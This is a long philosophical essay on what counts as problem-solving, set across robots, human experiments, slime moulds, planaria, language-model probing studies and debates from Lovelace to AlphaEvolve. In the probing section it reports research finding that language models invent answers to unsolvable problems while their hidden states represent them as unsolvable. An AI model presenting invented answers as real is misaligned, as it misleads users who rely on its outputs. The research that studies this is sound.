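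This clarifies Deutsch's view more than it changes it. He had already written in 2019 that we would know a thinking machine when we saw one, even though no test would help us build it. He is also no more optimistic about current methods. He told The Spectator that general intelligence was nowhere near and that existing language models were not the way to achieve it.

Altman's test has a weakness if the main evidence is the machine's own story. A language model trained on many scientists' memoirs could write a plausible account of why it chose quantum gravity, even if a user had told it to work on that problem. How the work began and what else the model could have worked on would be more informative.

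Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes a related distinction. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying in January 2026 that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" doing so. A few months later, Hassabis said he expected general intelligence in about 2030. He seems to think that finding good questions is harder but that better systems will eventually do it, whereas Deutsch thinks it requires a different kind of program.

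### Whether a rule for making goals is another kind of direction

A sceptic can say that MIDCA's designers directed it to clear the second mine, because they wrote the methods by which it forms goals. They had not mentioned that mine, but a diver ordered to clear any mine in a lane is still obeying the order when clearing an unexpected one. If the same is true of MIDCA, goal reasoning has given machines longer and more conditional orders, and people still do the recognising.

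However, people also recognise problems while following instructions. A hospital might tell a new nurse to watch for anything wrong with the patients. She notices that one man has not ordered lunch since he lost his hearing aid, and realises that he can't hear what is on offer. The hospital directed her to look for problems, but she recognised this one without being told that losing a hearing aid might stop a patient from ordering lunch.

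The nurse and the diver both follow a rule, but the diver's rule specifies what to look for and what to do about it, while the nurse's specifies only what to care about. MIDCA is closer to the diver. Suppose its designers had instead given it the general aim of keeping ships safe and some knowledge of what damages a hull. If MIDCA then identified a drifting log as a danger and towed the log away, they would have directed it to keep ships safe but not to recognise the log as a danger. Engineers can test for this difference by presenting a system with hazards that its designers never considered, much as Dennett asks what the man making a sandwich would do if the turkey were poisoned.

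People who hold the information-processing view may doubt that recognition is a separate step. Once the vehicle has the goal of keeping ships safe, a log in the lane creates an ordinary gap between that goal and the known means of reaching it. On this account, recognising a problem means noticing that something threatens an existing goal. That seems right for the log, and perhaps for the nurse. It is less convincing for the art students, whose only given goal was to produce a drawing. They had to decide what would make one drawing better than another before anything could count as falling short.

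Deutsch would still object that somebody else chose the aim of keeping ships safe. Any machine must start with some criteria it didn't choose, just as people do, but Deutsch can accept this because he demands that a thinker be able to revise its objectives, wherever they came from. MIDCA revises its list of goals. In Cox's formal version, however, the methods for revising goals are part of the agent's initial background knowledge, and nothing in the example changes those methods. By Deutsch's standard, then, a rule for making goals is a form of direction as long as the machine can't question the rule.

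### What the view implies for the robot

On the open route, the pharmacist presents the problem and the robot solves it. She, or perhaps the patient's doctor, recognised that the patient needed medicine. Cox would call the robot's part a puzzle, because the robot has no information about why the medicine should reach the clinic.

The robot at the closed bridge needs some recognition, because it has to connect the barrier with its mission. By Cox's definition, the closure is a problem because it limits the robot's choice of actions. Kondrakunta and colleagues use a stricter definition, by which the closure is a problem only if the robot can't reach the clinic until the bridge reopens. If there were a second bridge or a ferry, the closure would be a harmless surprise. On either definition, the robot, like the art students, would be finding a problem within a task that somebody else had set.

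The leaking pipe is the real test of this view. A robot with a gas sensor would first need some expectation about the air in the street for a high reading to count as a discrepancy. It would then have to explain the reading, because the cause could be a dangerous leak or a faulty sensor. Finally, it would have to see that the leak threatened the residents, even though the robot's own route was still open, and form a goal such as getting them out of their homes. If the designers had written a rule about gas, they would have done most of this work in advance. If they had given the robot only a general concern for people's safety, and it worked out the rest, it would have performed all three of Cox's tasks. Deutsch would want to know whether the robot could also have questioned that concern, or decided for itself whether the leak mattered more than the medicine.

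## Whether solving a problem requires being aware of it

Someone who says that a robot can't solve a problem because it isn't aware of one may mean any of three things:

- A solver must register the obstacle, so that its later behaviour depends on whether the way is blocked.
- A solver must represent the obstacle as a problem, by connecting it with a goal that it threatens.
- A solver must consciously experience the problem, so that being stuck feels like something.

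A robot that turns away from every striped barrier, even those not on its route, detects barriers without representing them as problems. When a Soar agent reaches an impasse, its substate describes why it can't go on, so the agent represents the impasse as a problem, though it may feel nothing.

The information-processing view requires the claim about registering and a modest version of the claim about representing, because the solver must have a goal and detect that it has no ready way to reach that goal. The recognition view requires a stronger version, since the mine-clearing vehicle must distinguish surprises that threaten a goal from those that don't. Neither view requires the solver to have experience. Among defenders of the tool view, Dretske rejected the argument from feeling and required something closer to a strict form of registering. Preston's argument that machines produce the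 results of thinking without thinking doesn't depend on any of the three claims.

People who tie problems to needs disagree about whether a being must have feelings to have a problem. For Jonas and the enactive theorists, a cell short of sugar can have a problem whether or not it feels anything. Someone who thinks that nothing can matter to a being without feelings must hold that only beings with feelings can have problems. On either view, a being can have a problem that it hasn't registered, like a man asleep in a house filling with gas.

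### People who can't say how they solved it

The American psychologist Norman Maier showed that people can solve a problem without being able to say what gave them the solution. *Reasoning in Humans* (Maier, 1931) describes an experiment with 61 people at the University of Chicago. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a room, and Maier asked each person to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The room also contained poles, clamps, pliers, extension cords and furniture.

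Most people soon found an easy solution, such as tying one cord to a chair placed between the two cords, lengthening a cord, or pulling one in with a pole. Maier then asked for a different one. He was interested in a fourth solution, which was to tie a weight to the cord in the middle of the room, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other cord.

Twenty-four people thought of the pendulum unaided. When the others had made no progress for a while, usually at least ten minutes, Maier walked to the window and set the middle cord swaying slightly as he passed, without telling them this was a hint. If that didn't help, he handed them the pliers and said they could solve the problem with these alone. Another 23 people thought of the pendulum after a hint, on average 42 seconds later, and 14 never did. Only seven of the 23 said the swaying cord had helped them.

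Maier considered whether these people had needed more time. He gave 55 others as long as they liked, and 80% of those who found the pendulum did so within ten minutes. At that rate, no more than about six of the original group would have found it later without a hint. He also considered whether people were reluctant to admit they had been helped. In a small side test, he twirled a weight on a string and, several minutes later, set the cord swaying. Three people found the pendulum, all after the cord swayed. All three credited the twirling weight, so they were evidently willing to acknowledge help but were mistaken about which hint had helped them.

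Maier concluded that the swaying cord had helped people solve the problem without their consciously experiencing it. However, they may have seen it sway and forgotten by the time he asked. Of the 15 people who thought of the whole solution at once and didn't mention the cord, 11 said he might have moved it but they had paid no attention, and only four said they hadn't seen it sway. Maier thought that a sudden idea covers up whatever came just before it, which could include something people had briefly noticed. His experiment is therefore better evidence that people don't know what led them to a solution than that they never experienced it.

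Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, relied less on memory because they asked about each problem as soon as a child had answered it. They gave German second graders problems like 18 + 5 − 5, which a child can answer without arithmetic by noticing that the last two numbers cancel. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, explains how Siegler and Stern detected this shortcut when a child didn't report it. Adding and subtracting typically took a child eight seconds or more. If a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating, and still said she had calculated, they counted this as an unconscious use of the shortcut.

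The researchers tested 39 children and followed the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first of eight weekly sessions. Almost 90% of these children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. Their average time fell from 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unconscious use to less than three seconds on the problem where they first used it. In four of the sessions, one group received only sums that the shortcut could solve. Children in this group used the shortcut unconsciously on 80% of the three problems just before they first reported it, compared with 9% of problems in the whole experiment. Lucky guesses wouldn't cluster just before the first report.

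Some children may still have known what they had done and said they had calculated because they thought that was the proper method. A computer simulation that Siegler later built with a colleague suggests another explanation. It reproduced the children's behaviour with only two strategies, calculating and the shortcut. In the simulation, the shortcut is used unconsciously when it interrupts a calculation already under way. If children's minds work similarly, a child who says she was adding may be correctly describing how she started. The simulation can report a strategy only once the number of uses multiplied by the average time per use passes a threshold, so a quick strategy must be used repeatedly before it can be reported. This explains the delay in terms of functional awareness and does not address what the children felt.

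In both studies, people knew they had a problem because a researcher had just given it to them, but they were sometimes unaware of a step toward the solution. The studies are therefore evidence that people can solve a problem without being aware of every step, but not that they can encounter or solve a problem without being aware of the problem itself.

Maier's results even give some support to the claim about representing. He thought that what people tried depended on what they took the difficulty to be. Those who thought their arms were too short looked for a pole, and when he gave them pliers, many wished for longer ones to use as tongs. To think of making a pendulum, they had to see the difficulty as getting the cord to come to them.

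### Slime moulds and flatworms

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a better candidate for a solver that doesn't know it has a problem. It is a single cell, large enough to see, that forms a network of tubes as it crawls. In *Intelligence* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues report putting one in a maze with food at two points. The mould spread through the whole maze, then withdrew from the dead ends and the longer paths until it connected the two pieces of food by the shortest route.

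In an article for Times Higher Education, the researchers wrote that slime mould can "solve a maze and similar problems" and asked whether it was intelligent. According to NPR's *Slime Mould Smarts* (2000), slime mould experts thought the result was unremarkable. The mould registers where the food is and how long each path is, since its growth depends on both. But it could produce this result without representing the maze, or representing being cut off from food as something wrong. Electric current in a maze of identical wires is also strongest along the shortest path, and nobody says the current solved the maze. Unlike the current, the mould needs the food, which matters to those who define problems in terms of needs.

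Slime moulds have always had to find food, but flatworms called planaria can adapt to a threat that their ancestors probably never met. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) exposed planaria to barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. The worms' heads disintegrated, but they grew new heads that barium didn't harm. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* calls this an impressive feat of problem-solving, because planaria are unlikely to have evolved a response to barium, and their cells must somehow adjust the right few genes out of thousands.

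Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, examined whether each worm had found its own solution. They put 50 worms in separate dishes of barium solution and 35 in plain water. Some in barium died. After 23 days, the researchers measured gene activity in 12 that had regrown their heads. In these worms, 132 of about 39,700 genes were significantly more or less active than in intact worms from plain water. The researchers also examined worms that had grown from tail pieces in plain water, and found that most of the 132 changes were not part of ordinary regrowth. The 2019 study did not make this comparison.

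Ten of the 12 worms showed one pattern of gene activity and two showed another, though the researchers warn that two worms are too few to establish a separate pattern. They describe the worms as capable of "transcriptional problem-solving" (transcription is the first step in using a gene). They suggest that the response may be "intrinsically encoded", because worms living alone and in groups arrived at very similar results.

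If the response was already encoded, the worm resembles a robot that handles the closed bridge with a general routine for blocked roads. A general response to disturbed cell chemistry might handle barium the same way. To show that the cells searched for a solution, researchers would need to see them try some changes and abandon others. Researchers can't do this yet, because measuring a worm's gene activity in this way kills it. Kapsetaki and colleagues also examined only worms that had fully recovered, so the results don't show what went wrong in those that died.

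Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who worked on both barium studies, has proposed a way to measure problem-solving without asking whether an organism is aware. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare the cost of an organism's path to a goal with the cost of a random search:

efficiency = log₁₀(cost of random search ÷ cost to the organism)

An organism that reaches its goal using a hundredth of the resources random search would need therefore scores 2. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that an amoeba moving towards a chemical and a planarian regrowing its head in barium are between 200 and 10²¹ times as efficient as random search. But a stone rolling downhill also reaches the bottom far sooner than one moving at random. Chis-Ciure and Levin could answer that a stone stops in the first hollow, whereas an intelligent system can reach the same goal by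 another route when circumstances change. This ability is a better test than efficiency, but testing for it requires deciding what the planarian's goal is. They accept that observers define both the goals and the possible actions, and they judge such descriptions by whether they lead to new discoveries.

The philosopher Fred Adams objects that genuine cognition requires representations, which can be mistaken and present things in one way rather than another. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that a planarian's cells store an electrical pattern that determines how many heads it will grow if injured. This can differ from the number it has now, so the pattern seems to represent a goal. If they are right, a planarian has part of what it needs to represent an injury as a problem, though this doesn't show that it represents barium as one. They also discuss a review by Loy and colleagues, which found that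 experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms have not all replicated.

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. In *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans*, Colaço (2023) notes that sceptics often accept that such behaviour happens and deserves study, but see no reason to call it cognitive. The blog post *Do bacteria think* argues that biologists would lose nothing by dropping words like "problem" when they describe bacteria. In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin writes that some colleagues consider his views an extreme form of animism, although he has based his laboratory's work on them.

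Under the information-processing definition, the worm had a problem only if it had a goal and lacked a ready means of reaching it. The barium experiments don't establish either condition. If problems are tied to needs instead, it is easier to say that the worm had a problem, since it would have died without a response, and that it solved the problem by regrowing its head.

### Signals of difficulty in language models

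Researchers can examine the inside of a language model more closely than that of a worm. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as how hard a problem is. If the probe can predict the difficulty of new problems, the hidden states contain information about it.

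In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes to predict problem difficulty from the hidden states of 60 models before they began to answer. On problems from a mathematics competition, the best probe's difficulty ranking correlated at 0.88 with a ranking based on human performance. On school mathematics problems rated by how well other language models performed on them, the best correlation was 0.58.

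Models often invent answers to unsolvable mathematics problems. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) looked inside models for information about whether a problem can be solved. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. Across seven models, the first probe scored between 0.66 and 0.87 and the second between 0.83 and 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

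When a model invented an answer instead of saying that the problem was unsolvable, the second signal differed much more than the first. Warning the models that a problem might have no solution also mainly changed the second signal. Xiros and colleagues conclude that models often represent a problem as unsolvable but don't say so. However, the first signal may not amount to knowledge. The probe for it was trained on the correct answers, so it could have learned to detect signs of missing information that the model never uses.

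A model may carry information about a problem's difficulty without using it, just as a tree doesn't use the information about its age in its rings. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the signal and see what happens. In steering, they push the hidden states in a direction associated with, for example, easy problems while the model is writing. Lugoloobi and Russell did this with a small mathematical model. Steering towards "easy" made it more accurate, and its answers were shorter and contained more computer code. But accuracy rose on easy and hard problems alike. In one example, the unsteered model had repeated a meaningless word until it ran out of space, so steering may have helped by breaking such loops rather than by changing an estimate of difficulty.

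Other results are mixed. Xiros and colleagues report that steering made models better at declining unsolvable problems, but they also describe a 2025 study by Sanyal and colleagues in which steering along a direction for solvability didn't change the final answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make answers correct more often. Steering changed the outputs, but not as intended, though the tests were small. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) instead erased the information about difficulty that a simple probe could read. The path of the model's hidden states still varied with difficulty, so the variation didn't depend on the erased signal.

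A model may still use a piece of information even when steering fails to change its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested three models on truthfulness and sentiment in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, and found that the direction that best detected a concept was never the one that best changed behaviour. Researchers who steer with a probe's direction may therefore be using the wrong one.

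These studies show that language models contain information about whether a problem is hard or impossible, but they give weaker evidence that the models use it. Finding this information with a probe is therefore not enough to establish functional awareness. When a model invents an answer to a problem that its hidden states represent as unsolvable, the information affects neither what the model does nor what it says. The German children, by contrast, used the shortcut in their answers before they could report it.

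Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and a probe shows that its hidden states distinguish dangerous gas from harmless smells. If the robot drives past the leaking pipe just as it would have without that information, it hasn't registered the leak in the sense that matters for solving problems. It has if the information makes it stop, though it hasn't necessarily registered the leak as a problem.

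### Why experience remains a separate question

Probing and steering experiments don't show whether being stuck feels like anything to a language model. A probe reads numbers from the model's hidden states, and steering changes those numbers and the text that follows. We would expect the same results whether or not the model felt anything. A model's own report is also weak evidence, because the model has learned from people's descriptions of frustration and relief and could produce similar ones without feeling either.

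Psychologists accept other people's reports of experience because other people resemble them in body, behaviour and speech, though Hauser noted that nobody can verify these reports. Planaria share some of our biology but can't report anything, while language models can produce reports but have no biology. Which resemblance matters more depends on what consciousness is, and measurements of problem-solving don't settle that. Chis-Ciure and Levin make no claim about consciousness in cells, but they think the possibility of consciousness should be taken seriously wherever the mechanisms associated with it in brains also occur.

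## Whether a determined computation differs from human problem-solving

A computation is deterministic if its starting state and inputs fix its result. Some people think this alone shows that computers don't solve problems, whether or not computers feel anything. In their view, a person working on a problem arrives at something new, while a program only works out the consequences of what somebody has already put into it.

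### What Lovelace denied

Critics of machine intelligence often quote Ada Lovelace, who translated an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea on Babbage's Analytical Engine and added long notes of her own. In *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas about the machine, but she also warned that people who overrate a new thing tend to underrate it afterwards.

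Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine could produce answers that people did not already have. Babbage's earlier machine, the Difference Engine, could extend a table only after a person had calculated its first values. The Analytical Engine needed only the right series of operations, even if nobody had ever carried them out. Lovelace gave the example of about 295 numbers that describe disturbances in the Moon's motion. Astronomers' published calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them and disagreed on the sign of 14. She thought most such discrepancies came from calculation errors, which the engine would eliminate.

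Ada Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine could follow different sequences of steps. In her procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, the engine takes one of two courses depending on whether a result is zero. She also suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form.

Ada Lovelace denied that the Analytical Engine could anticipate "any analytical relations or truths". In her view, it could give an answer that nobody knew, but only by a method that somebody knew how to order it to follow. Her claim is narrower than the popular saying that a computer gives back only what people put in, and harder to refute.

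### Turing's surprises

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to several versions of Lovelace's objection. He agreed that she had no evidence that the machines of her day could think for themselves. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer could think for itself, so could a large and fast enough Analytical Engine with the right program.

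Turing answered the claim that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from something they were taught. He also disputed the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they surprised him "with great frequency". He admitted that this was largely because he calculated carelessly, assuming for instance that the voltage in one place was the same as in another.

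Surprise is weak evidence of originality, because it depends on what the observer expected. Someone who forgets having set an alarm clock is surprised when it rings. Turing expected critics to say that his surprise at a machine came from a creative act in his own mind, and he replied that the same would be true if a person or a book had surprised him. His reply is fair, but it doesn't make surprise a reliable test of whether the machine did something original.

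Turing was more persuasive about why people expect no surprises from computers. He argued that they assume a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, and so they see no merit in working the consequences out. This assumption is false, since a person can know the rules of chess and still not see which moves will lose the game.

### Wiener, Samuel and the game of checkers

Ten years later, two scientists disagreed in the journal *Science* about a program that played checkers (draughts). Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations.

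Wiener described how a simple program gives fixed weights to factors such as the value of captured pieces and the freedom to move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also pauses to examine the record of past games. It works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and plays on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, a checkers program could beat its programmer. It still used only the factors its programmer had listed, and it was clumsy at finishing off an opponent. But Wiener said that people who had played against such programs found their tactics, and even their choice of weights, original.

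Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but he worried that they would understand too late. For example, a factory owner who programs his plant to produce as many bottles as possible may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, rejected this account of it. In his reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when a machine malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. The subsidiary ones would presumably include the General Problem Solver's subgoals, such as getting the traveller to the airport. Burck (1964) made the same point in a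 magazine article, *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, writing that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it".

Samuel held to his view for the rest of his career. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) agreed with Wiener's own statement that the dangers of machines did not come from any independent will. He described Wiener's later fears as almost paranoid.

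Neither man disputed that a program could play checkers better than its programmer. They disagreed about what this showed, so more wins by the program would not have settled their disagreement.

### Testing the argument

Lovelace's and Samuel's remarks suggest an argument with three premises:

1. The program and the input fix what the computer produces.
2. People supplied both the program and the input.
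3. Whoever supplies everything that fixes an answer has solved the problem.
4. Therefore, people solved the problem.

The first premise is true of any deterministic program. The second is true when a clerk types figures into a calculator, but less clearly true of a machine with sensors. The delivery robot's designers gave it a camera to get input, but nobody supplied its picture of the barrier at the closed bridge, which came from the street. The checkers program learned partly from the moves of opponents who were trying to win, not to teach it. Many people contributed to the information that determined the result, but no single person or team had all of it.

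The third premise is the weakest, because someone can have information that determines an answer without knowing the answer. The printed digits in a sudoku determine all the others, but a typesetter who copies them into a newspaper has not solved the puzzle.

A short computer search illustrates the same point. In the procedure it uses, you start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Starting from 26 this takes 10 steps, from 27 it takes 111, and from 28 it takes 18. A programmer who wants to know which starting number below a million takes the most steps can write about ten lines of code that try every number and record the longest run. Those lines completely determine the answer, which is 837,799, with 524 steps, but she can't tell this by looking at them. Following the same instructions on paper would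 take her more than 100 million steps, or over three years at one step a second.

A program can be even harder to predict from its output alone. Turing wrote a small program for a computer in Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. He challenged anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. The program was fully determined, and Turing knew why it replied as it did, but an observer would have seen no pattern.

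A defender of Lovelace can answer these examples by replacing the third premise with a better one. The programmer didn't know the answer, but she knew a method that was certain to find it. The new premise is that whoever supplies such a method has solved the problem, and that running the method is only labour. That seems reasonable for the ten-line search, but it doesn't cover programs whose programmers had no such method to give them.

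### Whether people are determined too

The original argument also proves too much if human brains are deterministic. A student's brain and what reaches her senses would then determine the proof she writes. Her genes, her upbringing and her teachers' lessons made her brain what it is, and she chose none of them. By the third premise, the credit for her proof would go to everyone and everything that shaped her.

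People sometimes answer that no set of rules could cover everything a person does. Turing agreed about rules of conduct, which are instructions someone can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. If red and green lights appear together, the driver has to decide for herself. But he distinguished these rules from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People could be subject to such laws without having a rule of conduct for every situation, and Turing thought no amount of observation could show that the laws don't exist.

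Nobody has established whether the brain is deterministic, but Samuel saw that his argument depended on the answer. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He evidently expected readers to find both options absurd. But many philosophers think that people's actions may well be mechanical in this sense and that people still solve problems. To persuade them, Samuel would need a further premise that distinguishes people from machines even if both are determined.

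The most likely difference between a computer's problem-solving and a person's is in where their goals come from. Programmers give a computer its goals because they want something from it, whereas nobody designed people to produce proofs or play checkers. This difference is real, but it concerns who wanted the problem solved, and a plumber can solve a problem that only the tenant cares about.

### Why randomness doesn't help

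One possible reply is to make the computer less determined. Turing recommended putting a random element into learning machines, and he illustrated its use with a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic program that counts up from 51 finds the answer, 81, on its thirty-first try. A program that guesses at random and keeps no record of its guesses needs 149 tries on average, because only one of the 149 numbers in the range works. Turing noted that guessing makes more sense when there are many solutions and a systematic search might have to start with a long stretch that contains none.

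Instructions and input no longer fix what the random program does, so the first premise of the argument is false of it. But it would be strange to credit this program with problem-solving and not the systematic one, since both recognise the answer by the same check and differ only in that the random program relies on luck to reach it. If the delivery robot tossed a coin to choose between waiting at the bridge and taking the ferry, its choice would be unpredictable but would show less problem-solving than if it had compared the two.

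The same is true of people. If a random event in a neuron made a chess player notice a winning move, she would be lucky, and we would give her credit for seeing that the move was good, not for the random event.

### Stored answers

Determinism therefore doesn't distinguish computers from people, or good problem-solvers from bad ones. Other contrasts better capture the difference people are looking for, and the clearest is between working out an answer and looking it up.

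The American philosopher Ned Block illustrated this contrast in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by imagining a machine built to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's contributions make sense. When the human judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block concluded that it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they decided which conversations made sense.

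Nobody could build this machine. Even with only ten sensible choices for each next word, there would be 10⁸⁰ conversations of 80 words, about as many as the atoms in the observable universe. Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, because he was arguing that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. But the size of these numbers means that a real system that deals sensibly with enough different questions can't be relying entirely on a list of answers.

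A pocket calculator passes this test. A table of all the sums of two eight-digit numbers would need 10¹⁶ entries, so the calculator adds digit by digit and carries. Working out an answer can still involve looking up parts of it. IBM's 1620 computer added pairs of digits by consulting a table in its memory. Schoolchildren also remember that 7 and 8 make 15 and use such facts to work out longer sums.

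Chess programs use both lookup and search. Many consult stored tables that give perfect play when seven or fewer pieces are on the board, and in those positions they are much like Block's machine. The middle of a game has far too many possible positions to store, so the programs have to search.

### Known methods and learned behaviour

Lovelace distinguished between following a known method and finding one. A calculator clearly follows a known method, because long addition always works and the designers knew that it did. The ten-line search does too, even though it produces a number that its author didn't know, so both tasks are exercises in the sense used for the Tower of Hanoi.

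A chess program is harder to classify. It could in principle find the best move by following every line of play to the end, but no computer has the time. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched a limited number of moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were. Its designers knew how to make it search, but they knew no procedure guaranteed to beat Kasparov, and none of them could have beaten him themselves. Whether the method was known in advance depends on how specifically we describe it. The designers knew the general method of searching and estimating, but the machine had to find a way to win a particular game as it played.

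Anything that finds a method can also be described as following a more general procedure, since it must work somehow. This is true of people too. A woman locked out of her house follows the general policy of trying likely things, but she still discovers that the back window is open. Lovelace's distinction is therefore useful only if we apply it to people and machines at the same level of description.

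People also distinguish behaviour that a programmer wrote from behaviour that a machine learned. Deep Blue's designers, advised by strong players, chose most of the features it used to judge a position. AlphaZero, a program Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned to judge positions by playing against itself.

Samuel would reply that people wrote the learning procedure too. Turing considered a similar puzzle about how a machine's rules could change if they already describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules that change are less sweeping and valid only for a time, and he drew a parallel with the constitution of the United States. Legislators can pass and repeal laws while the procedure for making them stays the same. The comparison supports Samuel to the extent that people wrote the constitution. But those people did not set this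 year's tax rates, and nobody can work out the rates from the constitution alone.

A machine that learns is therefore as determined as one that doesn't, but its knowledge comes from a different source. Turing noted that a learning machine's teacher is often largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, and he thought the claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do "appears strange in face of this". The claim is much more plausible for behaviour that a programmer wrote, because the programmer usually had to understand the task first.

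### A new way to multiply matrices

A mathematical result from 2025 shows where language models stand on all three contrasts. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the schoolbook method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a four-by-four matrix as a two-by-two matrix of smaller blocks and using his method twice reduces the 64 multiplications to 7 × 7, or 49. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs only 48 and also works for complex numbers. The company described this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years.

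AlphaEvolve combines language models with a program that scores their suggestions. It works roughly as follows:

1. People supply a starting program and an automatic test that measures how good its results are.
2. A language model reads the program and proposes changes to its code.
3. The system runs the changed program and scores the results.
4. It keeps the better versions and gives them to the language model as material for further changes.

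For matrix multiplication, the starting program itself searched for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. The language models rewrote parts of it, and the improved version found the method with 48 multiplications.

If the method was as new as the company said, AlphaEvolve can't have looked it up, whereas a language model that gives the capital of France is doing something much closer to recall. Some of the changes that AlphaEvolve's language models proposed may well have been techniques from code they were trained on, but mathematicians also get most of their techniques from books.

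AlphaEvolve came closer than the ten-line search to finding a method, in Lovelace's sense, rather than following one. Its designers knew how to order it to propose and test changes, but not how to order it to multiply these matrices in 48 steps, and they had no guarantee that it would ever do so. The system also altered the way it searched. A strict follower of Lovelace can still say that "propose, test and keep the best" was a known method, but that also describes much human research.

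Its behaviour was partly programmed and partly learned. Engineers wrote the cycle of proposing and testing, and the people who set the task wrote the test. The language models learned to suggest changes from a vast amount of text and code, most of it written for other purposes, and nobody wrote a rule for which changes to suggest. So the argument's second premise, that people supplied the program and the input, is true only in a very loose sense.

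### Whether origin still matters

Compatibilist philosophers hold that people can act freely even if everything they do is determined. David Hume, for example, thought that liberty was the power to act or not to act as one's will determines, and that a prisoner in chains lacks it. For compatibilists, whether an act is free depends on what kind of cause it has. A woman leaves a room freely if she goes because she has decided to, but not if guards carry her out.

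The same approach works for problem-solving. On this view, a solution belongs to whoever or whatever compared the possibilities, rejected the bad ones and arrived at it. If AlphaEvolve did this, the solution is its own even if it was bound to reach it, because a solver's conclusions should depend on the facts of the problem. Hauser could have given this answer to the objection from autonomy. He instead asked how people know that they themselves are free.

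A critic can accept all this and still insist that the solver's origin matters. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the American philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe and can predict everything in it. She creates a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie deliberates like anyone else, but many people feel that the act isn't fully his own. The relationship between a programmer and her program can look very similar.

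Suppose Diana wants Ernie to prove a theorem that she has already proved. Ernie finds the proof after months of work and many failed attempts. Diana solved the problem first, but it seems wrong to say that Ernie didn't solve it, just as students solve problems that their teachers solved long ago. Diana's plan undermines, at most, Ernie's claim to have originated the proof. Lovelace's verb, "originate", was therefore well chosen, because a designer's foresight casts more doubt on originality than on solving.

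AlphaEvolve's designers were not in Diana's position, because they had no method with 48 multiplications in mind when they built it. But they chose matrix multiplication as a task and decided that fewer multiplications would count as better. Someone who thinks that originating a result includes choosing the question can credit the designers with that choice and still say that the machine found the answer.

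## When an autonomous robot is a tool and when it is an agent

Engineers also call some robots tools and others agents, and the choice affects how they build the robots. The American roboticist Robin Murphy distinguishes three assumptions designers have made about a robot: that it is a tool, an agent, or a member of a team that includes people.

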